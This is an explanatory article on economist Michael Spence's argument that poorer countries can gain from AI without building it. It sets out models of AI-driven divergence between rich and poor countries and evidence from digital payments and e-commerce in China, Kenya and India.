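# Michael Spence on AI diffusion, developing economies and the digital divide

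## How poorer economies catch up, and why automation threatens the old route

Michael Spence is an economist and a former dean of Stanford University's Graduate School of Business. He shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in economics for work on how people signal qualities that others cannot observe. From 2006 he chaired the Commission on Growth and Development, a group of ministers, central bankers, business leaders and academics who studied how poor countries become richer. He now argues that a poorer country can gain from artificial intelligence without building it.

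Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use across countries, sectors and firms, as distinct from its invention. The digital divide is the gap between people or countries that can use digital technology productively and those that cannot. Both bear on the older question of how an economy far behind the richest ones can catch up. Spence's commission took up that question before anyone was asking it about AI.

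### Thirteen economies

The Commission on Growth and Development's 2008 *The Growth Report* started from the 13 economies that had grown by an average of at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or more since 1950.

An economy growing at 7 percent a year nearly doubles its output in ten years (1.07^10 ≈ 1.97) and multiplies it by about 5.4 in 25 years (1.07^25 ≈ 5.4). Output per person rises more slowly where the population is growing. With population growth of 2 percent a year, it would reach about 3.3 times its starting level after 25 years, which is still enough to change how most people live.

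| Economy | Income per person at the start | Income per person in 2005 | 2005 income as a multiple of the start | Period of high growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | $210 | $3,800 | 18.1 | 1960–2005 |
| China | $105 | $1,400 | 13.3 | 1961–2005 |
| South Korea | $1,100 | $13,200 | 12.0 | 1960–2001 |
| Singapore | $2,200 | $25,400 | 11.5 | 1967–2002 |
| Japan | $3,500 | $39,600 | 11.3 | 1950–1983 |
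| Taiwan | $1,500 | $16,400 | 10.9 | 1965–2002 |
| Hong Kong | $3,100 | $29,900 | 9.6 | 1960–1997 |
| Oman | $950 | $9,000 | 9.5 | 1960–1999 |
| Malta | $1,100 | $9,600 | 8.7 | 1963–1994 |
| Thailand | $330 | $2,400 | 7.3 | 1960–1997 |
| Malaysia | $790 | $4,400 | 5.6 | 1967–1997 |
| Indonesia | $200 | $900 | 4.5 | 1966–1997 |
| Brazil | $960 | $4,000 | 4.2 | 1950–1980 |

Incomes are in US dollars at constant 2000 prices. Only six of the 13 (Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Malta, Singapore and Taiwan) kept growing until they reached high-income levels.

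The Commission found five features in all of them. They made full use of the world economy as a source of knowledge and as a market. They avoided the worst inflation and debt crises. They saved and invested a large share of their income, and they let markets decide where labour and capital went. Their governments were capable, committed to growth, and credible when they promised people a share in it.

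Spence and his colleagues declined to turn this list into a programme because, they wrote, "no generic formula exists". Hong Kong's government largely left business alone, while others on the list used tax breaks and directed credit. The Commission therefore advised governments to experiment in small steps and drop what failed. It also expected priorities to differ by country. In 2008 it thought India should concentrate on infrastructure and the quality of schooling, and China on consumption.

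A study of only successful economies cannot show whether stagnant ones also saved heavily and had determined governments. If many did, those features do not explain success. The Commission partly addresses this weakness by conceding that it did not know the sufficient conditions for growth and could not say for sure that every ingredient was necessary. The evidence also includes some comparisons. Many developing countries were investing 2 percent of GDP or less in infrastructure, against 5 to 7 percent or more in fast-growing Asia. According to commissioner Han Duck-soo, South Korea grew by only 2 to 3 percent a year while it protected its home market in the 1950s, and by more than 7 percent after it turned to exports.

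The Commission was less cautious about openness, which it called the central lesson of its work. After Brazil's growth stalled, its exports fell by half as a share of GDP, to 6 percent by the mid-1990s. But Brazil was also going through a debt crisis and high inflation, and the Commission itself found the causes hard to separate. The 13 histories are better evidence that the export route can work than that it is the only route that can.

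### How catch-up growth works

Catch-up growth is fast growth in a poorer economy that adopts knowledge and technology already developed elsewhere. It is possible because learning something is easier than inventing it. Osaka's textile mills overtook Lancashire's by borrowing British designs and improving them. Sony beat the American company RCA in small radios with technology licensed from RCA. Rich economies already use the most advanced technology and have to wait for new inventions, which is why, in the Commission's view, they cannot grow at 7 percent.

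Borrowing is not automatic, however, and the Commission admitted that it did not know exactly how the successful economies had absorbed so much so fast. Foreign investment and study abroad were two known channels. More recent work suggests that much depends on the borrower. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Imam and Temple (2026) estimated that a country in the lowest-productivity group should expect to stay there for about 65 years if its human capital, roughly its population's schooling and skills, is below a certain threshold, and for about 25 years if it is above. A technology can therefore diffuse widely without its users' productivity catching up.

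Knowledge raises what an economy can produce, but someone has to buy the output. In a poor country the home market is small, so a factory that expands quickly soon has to cut its prices. In the world market, a newcomer can grow many times over before this happens. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan raised their manufactured exports from $4.6 billion in 1962 to $715 billion in 2004, in constant dollars. But relying on exports ties poor countries to rich ones. In his Nobel lecture, *The Slowing Down of the Engine of Growth* (1979), W. Arthur Lewis, a development economist from St Lucia, observed that for a century output in the developing world had sped up and slowed down with output in the developed world.

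Lewis is better known for explaining where the workers come from. His model has two sectors: a large traditional one, mostly farming, with more people than the work requires, and a small modern one that hires for profit. In a January newspaper column on Lewis, Spence (2022) put productivity in urban, labour-intensive manufacturing at three to four times the level in traditional sectors. Average income therefore rises when people move from traditional work to manufacturing. If 80 percent of workers farm and produce 1 unit each, while 20 percent work in factories and produce 3.5 each, the average is 1.5. If workers move until half are in each sector, the average rises by 50 percent to 2.25, even though output per worker within each sector hasn't changed.

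While farms still have surplus workers, factory wages stay low and employers can keep hiring. Growth then depends mainly on how fast a country builds factories, roads, ports and power stations. The Commission put the total public and private investment needed at 25 percent of GDP or more. The successful economies often spent another 7 to 8 percent on education, training and health. Most of the money came from domestic saving, and the Commission judged foreign capital an imperfect substitute. Public investment mattered because private factories earn more where roads are passable and electricity is reliable.

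Together, these steps make up the labour-intensive export route, in which a country develops by moving workers from farming into factories or services that use low wages to compete in world markets. The route ends when the surplus labour runs out, which economists call the Lewis turning point. Wages then rise across the economy, and further growth has to come from higher productivity within each sector. Spence wrote that China had reached this point 10 or 15 years earlier. Many countries stall at this stage, which is one reason so many middle-income economies have stopped catching up.

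### When machines compete with cheap labour

In 2008 the Commission considered one threat to this route, that prices might collapse if many poor countries exported labour-intensive goods at once. It concluded that demand would grow enough to absorb the goods, at least in the early stages. Automation is a different threat because it weakens the reason for putting factories in poor countries.

A product might cost $100 to make in a rich country, including $40 in wages. Moving production to a country where wages are a tenth as high would save the manufacturer $36 in wages. If machines cut the rich country's wage bill to $5, moving would save at most $4.50, and freight charges or a few power cuts may cancel out that saving. The poorer country's workers are as cheap and capable as before, but their low wages now save the manufacturer much less.

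Spence (2022) wrote in *Automation, Augmentation, Value Creation & the Distribution of Income & Wealth*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, that AI and advanced robotics were "making inroads" into the growth model that depends on low-cost labour, with textiles and clothing as his example. Labour costs were coming to matter much less in decisions about where to produce. He did not say the old route was closed, but he worried that it was not yet clear that poor countries had another way to generate growth and employment as effectively.

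Spence distinguished low-income countries from middle-income ones, for which he thought digital technology was a large net gain. Most middle-income countries had already left labour-intensive assembly behind, so they had less of it to lose. They also had fewer old systems in the way, which made it easier to leapfrog, or adopt a newer technology without first using the older one that richer countries had used. He thought low-income countries could share in some of these gains, including new digital businesses, if they had the digital infrastructure.

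In his column on Lewis, Spence argued that the world economy as a whole was passing its Lewis turning point, because decades of growth had used up most of the accessible cheap labour. Africa still had underused workers, but he thought they were unlikely to enter productive export sectors fast enough, or in large enough numbers, to prolong the old pattern. He thought labour's share of income would probably begin to recover, although automation might "counteract this process to some extent".

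Together, the two pieces suggest that scarcer labour elsewhere affects late starters in two opposing ways. It should make their workers more attractive to employers, but it also gives those employers a stronger reason to buy machines. Spence did not try to estimate which effect is larger.

### Two models of divergence

In a note to the *Daedalus* essay, Spence cited a paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz to support the point that new technology can leave workers as a whole worse off. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz argued that it can also leave whole countries worse off.

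In Korinek and Stiglitz's basic model, world output is Y = K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. A developing country owns only labour. It exports labour-intensive goods and imports finished products, so its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, are in effect its wage. An invention then raises α, as machines take over part of the work. World output rises, which tends to raise wages, but labour's share of that output falls. Korinek and Stiglitz showed that the fall in labour's share outweighs the rise in output, and wages fall, whenever capital per worker is below e^(1/(1−α)), in units where firms adopt the invention only if capital per worker exceeds 1.

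If capital per worker is 2 and α rises from 0.35 to 0.45, world output increases by about 7 percent, but the wage falls by about 9 percent. A country with only labour to sell therefore becomes poorer. For a small rise in α from the same starting point, the model implies that any country with less than about 44 percent of the world's average capital per worker becomes poorer.

A government could tax the winners within its own country and compensate the losers, but no institution exists to do this between countries. Korinek and Stiglitz doubted that governments would find the political will even if one existed. Their result therefore depends on the technology, but also on countries owning very different amounts of capital and on the winners keeping their gains.

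Whether workers lose also depends on the time horizon. When machines earn more, people build more of them, and the extra capital raises wages again. If capital and labour are the only inputs and the long-run return on capital stays the same, workers must end up better off. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the loss can be permanent because they add a third input that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals. If that input is scarce enough, its owners can take more than the entire gain from automation.

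The second model comes from *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, by the IMF economists Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020). The title refers to the nineteenth century, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The economists assumed two regions that differ only in overall productivity, with income per person 15 times higher in the rich one. Workers cannot move between regions. Both regions can use "robots", which include AI and related technologies as well as industrial machines. The "AI revolution" is a doubling of the robots' productivity in both regions.

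The outcome then depends on how easily robots replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Robots are more worth buying where workers are expensive, so the rich region has far more of them when the improvement arrives. In the model, the ratio of robots per worker between the two regions equals their wage ratio raised to the power σ. If wages in the rich region are ten times higher, it has ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, and a thousand times as many when σ is 3. When σ is 3, the rich region's GDP per person eventually rises by about 39 percent and the poor region's by much less, whereas the two regions gain equally when σ is 1.

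In this version the poor region still gains in the long run, but it can lose in the meantime. Its savers send their money to the rich region, where robots earn higher returns, and its stock of factories and equipment shrinks for a time. Closing the border to capital prevents most of that dip, but the poor region's savers then forgo the income from owning robots abroad. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) presents a later model in which political blocs restrict investment. Its results are less encouraging, because the barriers make AI more expensive to adopt in the countries that depend most on foreign capital and technology.

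Alonso and colleagues' model produces a permanent fall in the poor region's income only when it includes two kinds of worker and two kinds of goods. Robots replace unskilled workers and assist skilled ones. The poor region, where only 2 percent of workers are skilled, specialises in the goods that need unskilled labour, and the price of those goods falls, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. If robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price would move in the poor region's favour. This qualification is important because AI systems now write software and draft documents, and much of that is skilled work.

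Alonso and colleagues found that robots per factory worker varied more than proportionally with wages across 43 countries in 2010, which they took as only a rough indication that σ is above 1. Their data cover industrial robots rather than AI. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a study of occupational tasks, adds some support. It finds that where AI matters to a task in low- and middle-income countries, it mostly substitutes for labour. In low-income countries, however, more than half of the tasks exposed to automation are rule-based routines in which AI is less often central. The assumption that machines replace labour therefore looks right for now, but the size of the effect in the poorest countries is much less certain. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a Latin American economy where about half the workforce is informal, and its results also depend on whether AI replaces workers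 or complements them. If AI complements formal workers, cheaper AI raises their wages and employment.

Countries that use AI without building it have to pay foreign suppliers for it. In a newer model, *Burning the Bridge*, Levy Yeyati (2026) examined firms that replace local staff with foreign AI agents once wages can fall no further. An exporter that does this can earn the foreign currency to pay the supplier by selling more abroad. An accounting firm with only local clients cannot, and part of what those clients pay now leaves the country. Using Brazilian accounts, Levy Yeyati calculated that further adoption in local services reduces domestic value added if suppliers' bargaining share of the cost saving is above about 0.15, however cheap the agents are to run. For exporters, the threshold is about 0.66. Consumers may still be better off overall because the services become cheaper. Nobody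 has yet measured the share that suppliers actually take, so these thresholds are a guide to what to watch for, not a forecast.

The basic models of Korinek and Stiglitz and of Alonso and colleagues also leave out faster learning from richer countries, the part of catch-up growth that Spence's commission put first. Alonso and colleagues hold the productivity gap between the regions fixed. They acknowledge that they excluded leapfrogging, which would help poor countries, and learning through manufacturing, whose loss would hurt them. If AI makes it cheaper to acquire and apply what richer countries already know, the productivity gap could narrow while the value of cheap labour falls.

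## Spence's argument that poorer countries can gain from AI without building it

Spence expects AI to make this kind of learning cheaper and thinks a poorer country can benefit without building its own models. He made the case in an essay, an interview and two newspaper columns between September 2024 and December 2025. Over that period he grew more hopeful about what such countries could do with AI and put more weight on governments' role in spreading it.

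### From consumers of AI to adapters of it

Spence's essay for the IMF's magazine, *AI's Promise for the Global Economy* (2024), is mostly about large economies that were running short of workers and productivity growth. US productivity grew 1.68 percent a year from 1998 to 2007 but only 0.38 percent a year from 2010 to 2019, and Spence saw AI as the best chance of a recovery. He called China an AI powerhouse and expected India to become a growing force. He thought other emerging economies might benefit greatly from AI applications but would be "largely consumers" of technology from the US and China for at least the next few years.

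He was more definite in MBZUAI's *Nobel Laureate Michael Spence on how AI is redefining the global economy* (October 2025), an interview with an AI university in Abu Dhabi. Asked whether advanced economies would get most of the productivity growth, he said no. The gains might reach them a little sooner than some emerging economies, but he knew of no reason for them to be larger there. He expected a few countries to dominate the development of new AI for a decade or more, and many more to use it.

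In November 2025 Spence wrote a column after visiting Kazakhstan, where nearly everyone he met was enthusiastic about AI. He argued that people who fear an "AI digital divide" are thinking about only one part of the AI revolution, the building of powerful tools. The other part is adapting those tools to local problems, which he considered "wide open for innovation across a broad range of countries". He still didn't expect emerging economies to lead in building models. But when a firm adapts a model for local clinics, some of the skill and income from that work stays in the country.

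### Why using a model costs less than building one

Spence named talent, computing power and electricity as the main barriers to building more powerful models. Developers pay for most of these before anyone uses the model, so the countries and companies with the most customers have a large advantage.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and one cent per question to run. A country with 10 million users that built its own model would have to recover $100 per user for development alone. A country that uses a foreign model avoids this expense, although the developer will charge more than one cent per question to recover its own costs.

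Open-weight models lower the price further. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters and run it, or fine-tune it with a little more training on local examples, such as farmers' questions in a regional language. Because several companies can offer the same model, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Levy Yeyati finds that foreign AI can reduce domestic income when its suppliers keep too much of the savings. Open-weight models can make this less likely, because a firm with a free alternative is better placed to refuse a high price.

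Spence's most fully developed example was lending. Many people in poorer countries have few assets and no financial records, so a bank cannot tell a reliable borrower from an unreliable one without an expensive check. A lender that spends $20 on the check has to add 20 percentage points to the interest on a one-year loan of $100, but only one point if software can check the applicant's payment history for $1. Spence argued that such histories build up as people switch from cash to digital payments, and that AI could then make small loans profitable on a large scale. Lenders still cannot assess people who use cash this way, because they have no digital payment history.

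His other main example was learning. A student without a tutor can ask questions of a model that draws on written knowledge in almost every field, and an AI assistant can teach a new employee in customer service, nursing or software the methods of experienced colleagues. Spence's commission had found that successful economies spent heavily on education and training, so if AI makes skills cheaper to acquire, it affects growth well beyond the technology sector.

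### What has to be in place first

Spence said these gains depend on reliable electricity and on mobile internet that is fast and cheap enough for everyday use. Cheap data plans also matter, in his account, because people who are online generate the data on which many AI applications run. Institutions then have to be able to share that data securely, with the permission of the people it describes. He took India's digital payment system as his model for this.

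In December 2025 Spence published a second column, on how AI spreads through an economy. He added computing capacity and skills to the list, with skills ranging from advanced engineering and management to the ordinary ability to use AI tools. He also warned that fragmented or inaccurate data would slow progress. A year earlier he had written that data was not a major constraint, but he was discussing how companies build large language models, for which the internet supplies plenty of text. An AI system that schedules treatment at a clinic needs patient records, which are not on the internet.

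Spence wrote that many emerging economies already met the basic conditions. The poorest countries are further from meeting them. Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). An AI tutor would be especially useful in a school with too few teachers, but many such schools cannot yet run one.

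The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) supports both halves of Spence's position. The report says that developing countries can benefit from AI without building enormous general-purpose models, but that importing AI tools is not enough because countries have to adapt them to local languages and institutions.

### Diffusion within a country

Spence called AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most parts of an economy can use. He expected its effect on productivity to follow a J-curve, in which investment in a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. For example, a hospital where 100 staff treat 10,000 patients a year might have ten of them spend a year putting records in order. It would treat about 9,000 patients that year, and its measured productivity would fall by 10 percent. If good records and AI then allowed the full staff to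 treat 12 percent more patients than at the start, the hospital would treat 11,200 a year from then on.

Nobody knows how high the curve will rise. In 2024 Spence said that AI might begin to have a meaningful effect on labour productivity by the end of the decade, but stressed that this was a guess. In Khanna's *Now you see it, now you don't* (2026), an interview published in June, he suggested that the transformation might barely show up in economic statistics and could widen wealth inequality.

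Spence thought the height of the curve would depend mostly on how many sectors adopted AI. Technology, finance and professional services had moved quickly, while health care and construction, which employ far more people, had lagged. Suppose AI raises output by 20 percent wherever firms use it. If the sectors that adopt it produce a fifth of national output, the economy gains 4 percent. If every sector adopts it, the gain is 20 percent.

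In his 2024 essay, Spence cited studies of earlier digital technologies to argue that divergence between sectors and firms was "possible or even likely" if governments left adoption entirely to the market. By December 2025 he was warning of a two-speed pattern in the United States, where the government was leaving adoption largely to companies. Small builders cannot afford to experiment as banks and software firms do, and no single hospital can merge the records of a whole health system or rewrite the rules on their use. He wanted governments to work on these obstacles sector by sector, as China was already doing. He admired China's approach, although in 2024 he had cautioned against picking winners.

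He made this warning about one rich country and did not spell out what it implies for poor ones. In the OECD paper *AI and the global productivity divide* (2025), Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues argued that poorer countries risk gaining less from AI because they have few knowledge-intensive services, where most of the gains occur. If AI stays in the sectors that adopted it first, the two-speed pattern within each country also creates a gap between countries.

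### What a ten-year delay costs

Suppose two countries are on the same income path, one ten years behind the other. If the leader grows at 2 percent a year, its income is 22 percent higher than the follower's (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). If the leader has been growing at 6 percent for ten years and the follower has yet to speed up, the leader's income is 79 percent higher (1.06^10 ≈ 1.79). The follower is ten years behind in both cases, but the income gap is wider when the leader grows faster.

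*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applies this reasoning to a much faster acceleration. It divides the economy into tasks that either people or machines can do, and firms switch a task to machines once machines are cheaper. As machine costs fall, rich countries switch first because they have higher wages, better power supplies, cheaper finance and more skilled managers. If machine costs halve every three years and a poor country starts with a cost ratio ten times less favourable, it reaches the same point about ten years later, because closing a tenfold gap takes about 3.3 halvings.

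Historical evidence also informed the choice of ten years. Poor countries lagged rich ones by about six years in getting the internet, and by six to eight years in getting personal computers and mobile phones. These delays have been shrinking, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use a technology after it arrives has been widening. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of Sub-Saharan Africa.

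*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) gives a formula for the model's result. Once both paths have reached the higher growth rate, a poor country that adopted AI without delay is e^(B×D) times as rich as it would have been had it adopted late, where B is the growth that AI adds each year and D is the delay in years. In the paper's central case, growth rises from 2 to 18 percent, so B is 0.16, and with a ten-year delay the factor is e^1.6, or 4.95.

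That growth rate is the weakest part of the estimate. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) called growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years and considered 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. The table applies the same formula to their figures and Latham-Proença's.

| Assumption | Growth reached | Income without the delay, as a multiple of income with a ten-year delay |
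|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas, lower figure | 4% | 1.22 |
| Moll and Imas, higher figure | 5% | 1.35 |
| Latham-Proença, machines take over half of the tasks people now do | 7.7% | 1.77 |
| Latham-Proença, machines take over three-quarters | 12.1% | 2.75 |
| Latham-Proença, machines take over all | 18% | 4.95 |

Even the loss in the first row is serious for a poor country, but it is far smaller than a fivefold gap. The multiples also compare two futures for the same country. AI makes the country richer in both, and nothing in the model later closes the gap between them.

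The high figures depend on robots also taking over most physical work. Latham-Proença conceded that his main point matters much less if they don't, because poor countries could then specialise in the remaining physical work. In a later essay, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), he advised these countries to help their firms acquire as much AI-enhanced machinery as possible. Spence's examples need far less capital, since a phone is enough for a lesson or a loan application. A ten-year delay is therefore more plausible for automated factories than for those uses.

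### Whether AI is worth as much where other things are scarce

Spence's argument assumes that AI is about as useful in a poor country as in a rich one once the basics are in place. The economist Daniel Björkegren doubted this in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (2026). He argued that how much results improve as intelligence becomes more plentiful depends on complements, the things that make AI more valuable. Poor countries have fewer of them, and the shortage goes beyond electricity and data centres.

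The scarce complements to AI include workers who can use it in their jobs. Fewer than 10 percent of workers in low- and middle-income countries are managers, professionals or technicians, compared with 41 percent in high-income countries. Firms in rich countries are introducing AI by asking these workers to use it in their existing jobs. If AI made each of them 20 percent more productive, the average gain across the workforce would be about 8 percent in a rich country and less than 2 percent in a poorer one, counting all workers equally. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) likewise found from usage figures that a small group of professionals generates virtually all the value of AI use in developing economies.

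AI systems also need records to work from. A system can reorder stock for a shop that tracks its sales on a computer, but not for one whose owner keeps the numbers in her head. Some problems can't be solved with more analysis. Björkegren doubted that millions of data scientists would do much for smallholder farms, because other things hold farming back.

He also gave reasons the objection might be wrong. If intelligence becomes cheap enough, people will apply it to problems that were never worth hiring someone to solve, so a small manufacturer could get design work that once took a team of engineers. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people and the United States has 37, so for many Kenyans the alternative to an AI system's medical advice is no advice. Good advice is therefore more valuable, but mistakes are also more dangerous because patients have few ways to seek redress.

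Björkegren and Spence differ most clearly over automation. Spence wanted developers to favour tools that assist workers over tools that replace them. Björkegren expected that tools for assisting knowledge workers would benefit rich countries more, because most of those workers are there. He thought a system that does the whole job might help more people in a country with very few accountants or engineers, including a shopkeeper with little schooling who needs a marketing plan, though he expected such systems to need some expert oversight. But Spence's examples include people with no tutor and employees with little experience, so he was not thinking only of tools for established professionals.

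Imam and Temple left the outcome open. They expected AI to reinforce existing gaps if it mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms, and to narrow them if it makes learning and adapting technology easier where those abilities are weak. Björkegren has since returned to the question with fellow economists Lagakos and VanVuren in *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (2026).

Björkegren's objection applies less to Spence's examples than to Spence's broader hopes for growth. Björkegren accepted that even basic AI improves access to information in places the web has barely reached, and Spence's examples of lessons and health advice are uses of this kind. His doubts concern newer systems that plan and carry out long tasks, which depend more on digital records and on skilled people to direct them.

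### Whether poorer countries will keep their access to models

Spence also assumed that good models would be available to adapt, though he knew that politics could interfere. His December column listed trade in advanced semiconductors among the factors affecting diffusion, and a summary of a May 2026 interview, *Nobel Laureate Michael Spence on China-US relations, AI and global monetary system*, contrasted AI's potential with the disruption from geopolitical conflict.

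In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. Their developers depend partly on American chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used such centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. According to unnamed sources cited by *The Business Times* in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

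For a country that only uses these models, a slower supply of new ones is a fairly small problem. If the rule put its models another year behind, and AI was adding four percentage points to growth, the country would lose about 4 percent of its income. On the same assumption, a ten-year delay in adopting AI would cost it about a third of its income. This comparison holds only while Chinese companies continue to publish their models. Users can keep the models they have already downloaded, but nobody has promised to release the next versions.

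Open-weight models also cannot replace frontier models for every use. Björkegren noted that the most capable systems require a lot of computing power, and advised governments to work with leading developers to make sure those developers' models handle local languages well. He also recommended having several suppliers of models and data centres, to keep prices down and reduce the risk from a political dispute.

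Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AI in a Fragmenting World*, found that economies that keep trade and technology links across rival blocs can attract business that political barriers divert from elsewhere, and may end up better off than if the world had not split. For the economies of the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, they said this would depend on cheaper trade in AI, better preparation and more local capacity to use it.

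## What China, India and Kenya show about digital leapfrogging

Seven years before his columns on AI, Spence made a similar case for mobile payments and online shopping. In a 2018 column, *The Digital Key to Inclusive Growth*, he and Chen Long, director of the Luohan Academy, a research institute in Hangzhou, noted that automation was already starting to weaken labour-intensive exports as a route to growth. They thought digital marketplaces and payment systems could offer many developing economies "a powerful, affordable, and inclusive growth engine".

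Their main example was China, where most people paid in cash until phone payments arrived. Chinese consumers skipped the cheques and bank cards that richer countries still use, and they had more reason to switch because they had few alternatives to cash.

### How a payment becomes a loan

The column argued that a shopkeeper's digital payments build up a record that lenders can check, an argument Spence later applied to AI. Without such a record, a lender would want collateral, such as a house it could sell if she didn't repay. Spence and Chen therefore called data "the new collateral".

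A payment record helps a lender see which borrowers are likely to repay, but the lender can't sell it after a default, so the comparison is a little loose. If 10 out of 100 equal loans fail completely, the lender has to charge the other borrowers about 11 percent to get its money back (100/90 ≈ 1.11). If better information cuts the failures to three, about 3 percent is enough (100/97 ≈ 1.03).

The shopkeeper can use a loan to buy more stock, but her village may not have enough customers for the extra stock. An online marketplace lets her sell to the rest of the country, and those sales add to her record and help her get a larger loan. Spence and Chen thought many people could do this because taking part required fairly little skill, although they had to be able to read.

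### The Chinese figures and where they came from

Spence co-wrote Luohan Academy's *Digital Technology and Inclusive Growth* (2019), which sets out the Chinese evidence. Mobile payments in China grew from $15 billion in 2011 to $22 trillion in 2017, more than 100 times the American total. The 2017 figure exceeds China's GDP that year, about $12 trillion, because payment totals count the same money each time it changes hands. The figure therefore indicates how widely people paid by phone but doesn't measure how much richer they became.

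About 10 million small firms and startups were selling on Taobao, Alibaba's largest online marketplace, and women ran about half of them. Over three years Ant Financial, Alibaba's financial affiliate, made loans without collateral to more than 8 million small firms. Applying took three minutes, and software approved the loan in one second with no employee involved. These figures don't include how many borrowers would have found a loan elsewhere or how many grew afterwards.

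The academy's researchers argued that making technology easier to use mattered as much as teaching people new skills. In Shaji, a poor village that had lived on farming and recycling plastic, a college dropout named Han Sun began selling home-designed furniture online, and neighbours did the same. Some had never learned pinyin, the system for spelling Chinese in Roman letters, so they used software that recognised handwritten characters. In less than ten years Shaji became China's largest cluster of online furniture sellers.

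To see whether poorer regions shared in the growth, the researchers plotted each province's income per person against three measures of activity on Taobao and its sister site Tmall: the sites' share of retail sales, the variety of goods people bought and the yearly growth in spending. For Taobao, they also compared the numbers of new and existing sellers. People in poorer provinces spent at least as large a share of their money online, bought a greater variety of goods and increased their spending faster.

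Faster growth in a poor province doesn't always mean that it is closing the gap with a rich one. If online spending per person rises from 100 to 400 yuan in the poor province and from 1,000 to 3,000 in the rich one, it quadruples in the first and triples in the second, but the gap widens from 900 to 2,600 yuan. The plots also don't show that online trade raised anyone's income. Roads, mobile coverage and public spending may have improved in the same provinces over the same years, and a plot of two variables cannot separate their effects from those of online trade.

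The researchers also had close ties to Alibaba, the company they were studying. Its founder, Jack Ma, created the academy in 2018 and wrote a foreword to the report. Teams at Alibaba and Ant supported the work, and much of the data came from Alibaba's sites. Spence sat on the academy's academic committee, which promised to operate independently. Some figures came from outside, including a Peking University index in which provinces became more alike in their use of digital finance. But the researchers concluded that competitors could mostly still challenge China's largest platforms, a question in which Alibaba had an interest. Spence called the growth "startlingly inclusive" in a comment quoted in NYU Stern's *Professor Michael Spence comments on new research* (2019).

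### A trial in 100 villages

The results of a randomised trial were less favourable. From 2014 to 2018 the Chinese government and a large e-commerce company brought online trade to more than 40,000 villages. The company built warehouses, paid for deliveries between each village and the county's main town, and installed a terminal where a manager helped people buy and sell. For *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce* (2018), Couture, Faber and colleagues randomly chose 60 villages to receive the programme and 40 to go without, and surveyed households a year later. The company opened in only 38 of the 60 villages and also in five of the 40, and the researchers corrected for this.

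The study found no significant effect on incomes. About 15 percent of households used the service, and their cost of retail goods fell by about 5 percent. The average fall across all households was less than 1 percent. Users tended to be younger and richer, and to live in more remote villages. The benefits were concentrated in villages that no parcel company had served before, so the deliveries probably mattered more than the help at the terminal.

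A year may be too short for new businesses to grow, so Couture and colleagues also examined the company's records for about 12,000 villages. Shipments out of the villages were still rising after two years but had reached only about ten a month per village. Even on generous assumptions, these shipments added at most 0.17 percent to local income.

The trial didn't test mobile payments or credit, and the villages already had internet access. Its results do suggest Shaji is an exception. Taobao gives the title "Taobao Village" to places that already sell a lot online, so their success is a poor guide to what an ordinary village can expect. The academy's claims about shoppers in remote places are better supported than its claims about sellers. When the academy described the trial in *E-Commerce Connects the Countryside in China* (2020), it reported the lower living costs but not the lack of income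 gains.

### Kenya's phone money

Kenya's M-Pesa, which launched in 2007, lets people send money by text message from a basic phone, without the internet. Agents, many of them in remote villages, exchange cash for a balance on the phone, so users don't need a bank branch.

Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty. They compared households that gained many M-Pesa agents within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010 with households that gained few, and measured both groups' consumption in 2014. The effects were larger in households headed by women. Suri and Jack also estimated that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail as their main occupation.

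The agents' locations were not random. Suri and Jack checked that households' earlier circumstances did not predict where agents appeared, but by 2014 they had lost track of 35 percent of the households outside Nairobi. *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, 2019) disputed the poverty finding. A replication published by 3ie, which promotes the evaluation of development programmes, supported Suri and Jack's earlier, narrower finding that M-Pesa helps families cope with shocks because relatives can send money quickly.

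M-Pesa is therefore fairly good evidence that cheap payments help poor people, though the 2 percent figure is uncertain. It is weaker evidence that payments lead to loans, because Suri and Jack attributed the gains mainly to saving, resilience and changes of occupation.

### India's payments and data system

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which opened in 2016, connects banks and payment apps. A customer using Google Pay can send money from an account at one bank to a shop's account at another, instantly and without a fee. UPI handled 1 million payments in October 2016. IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) reports 24.7 billion in November 2026.

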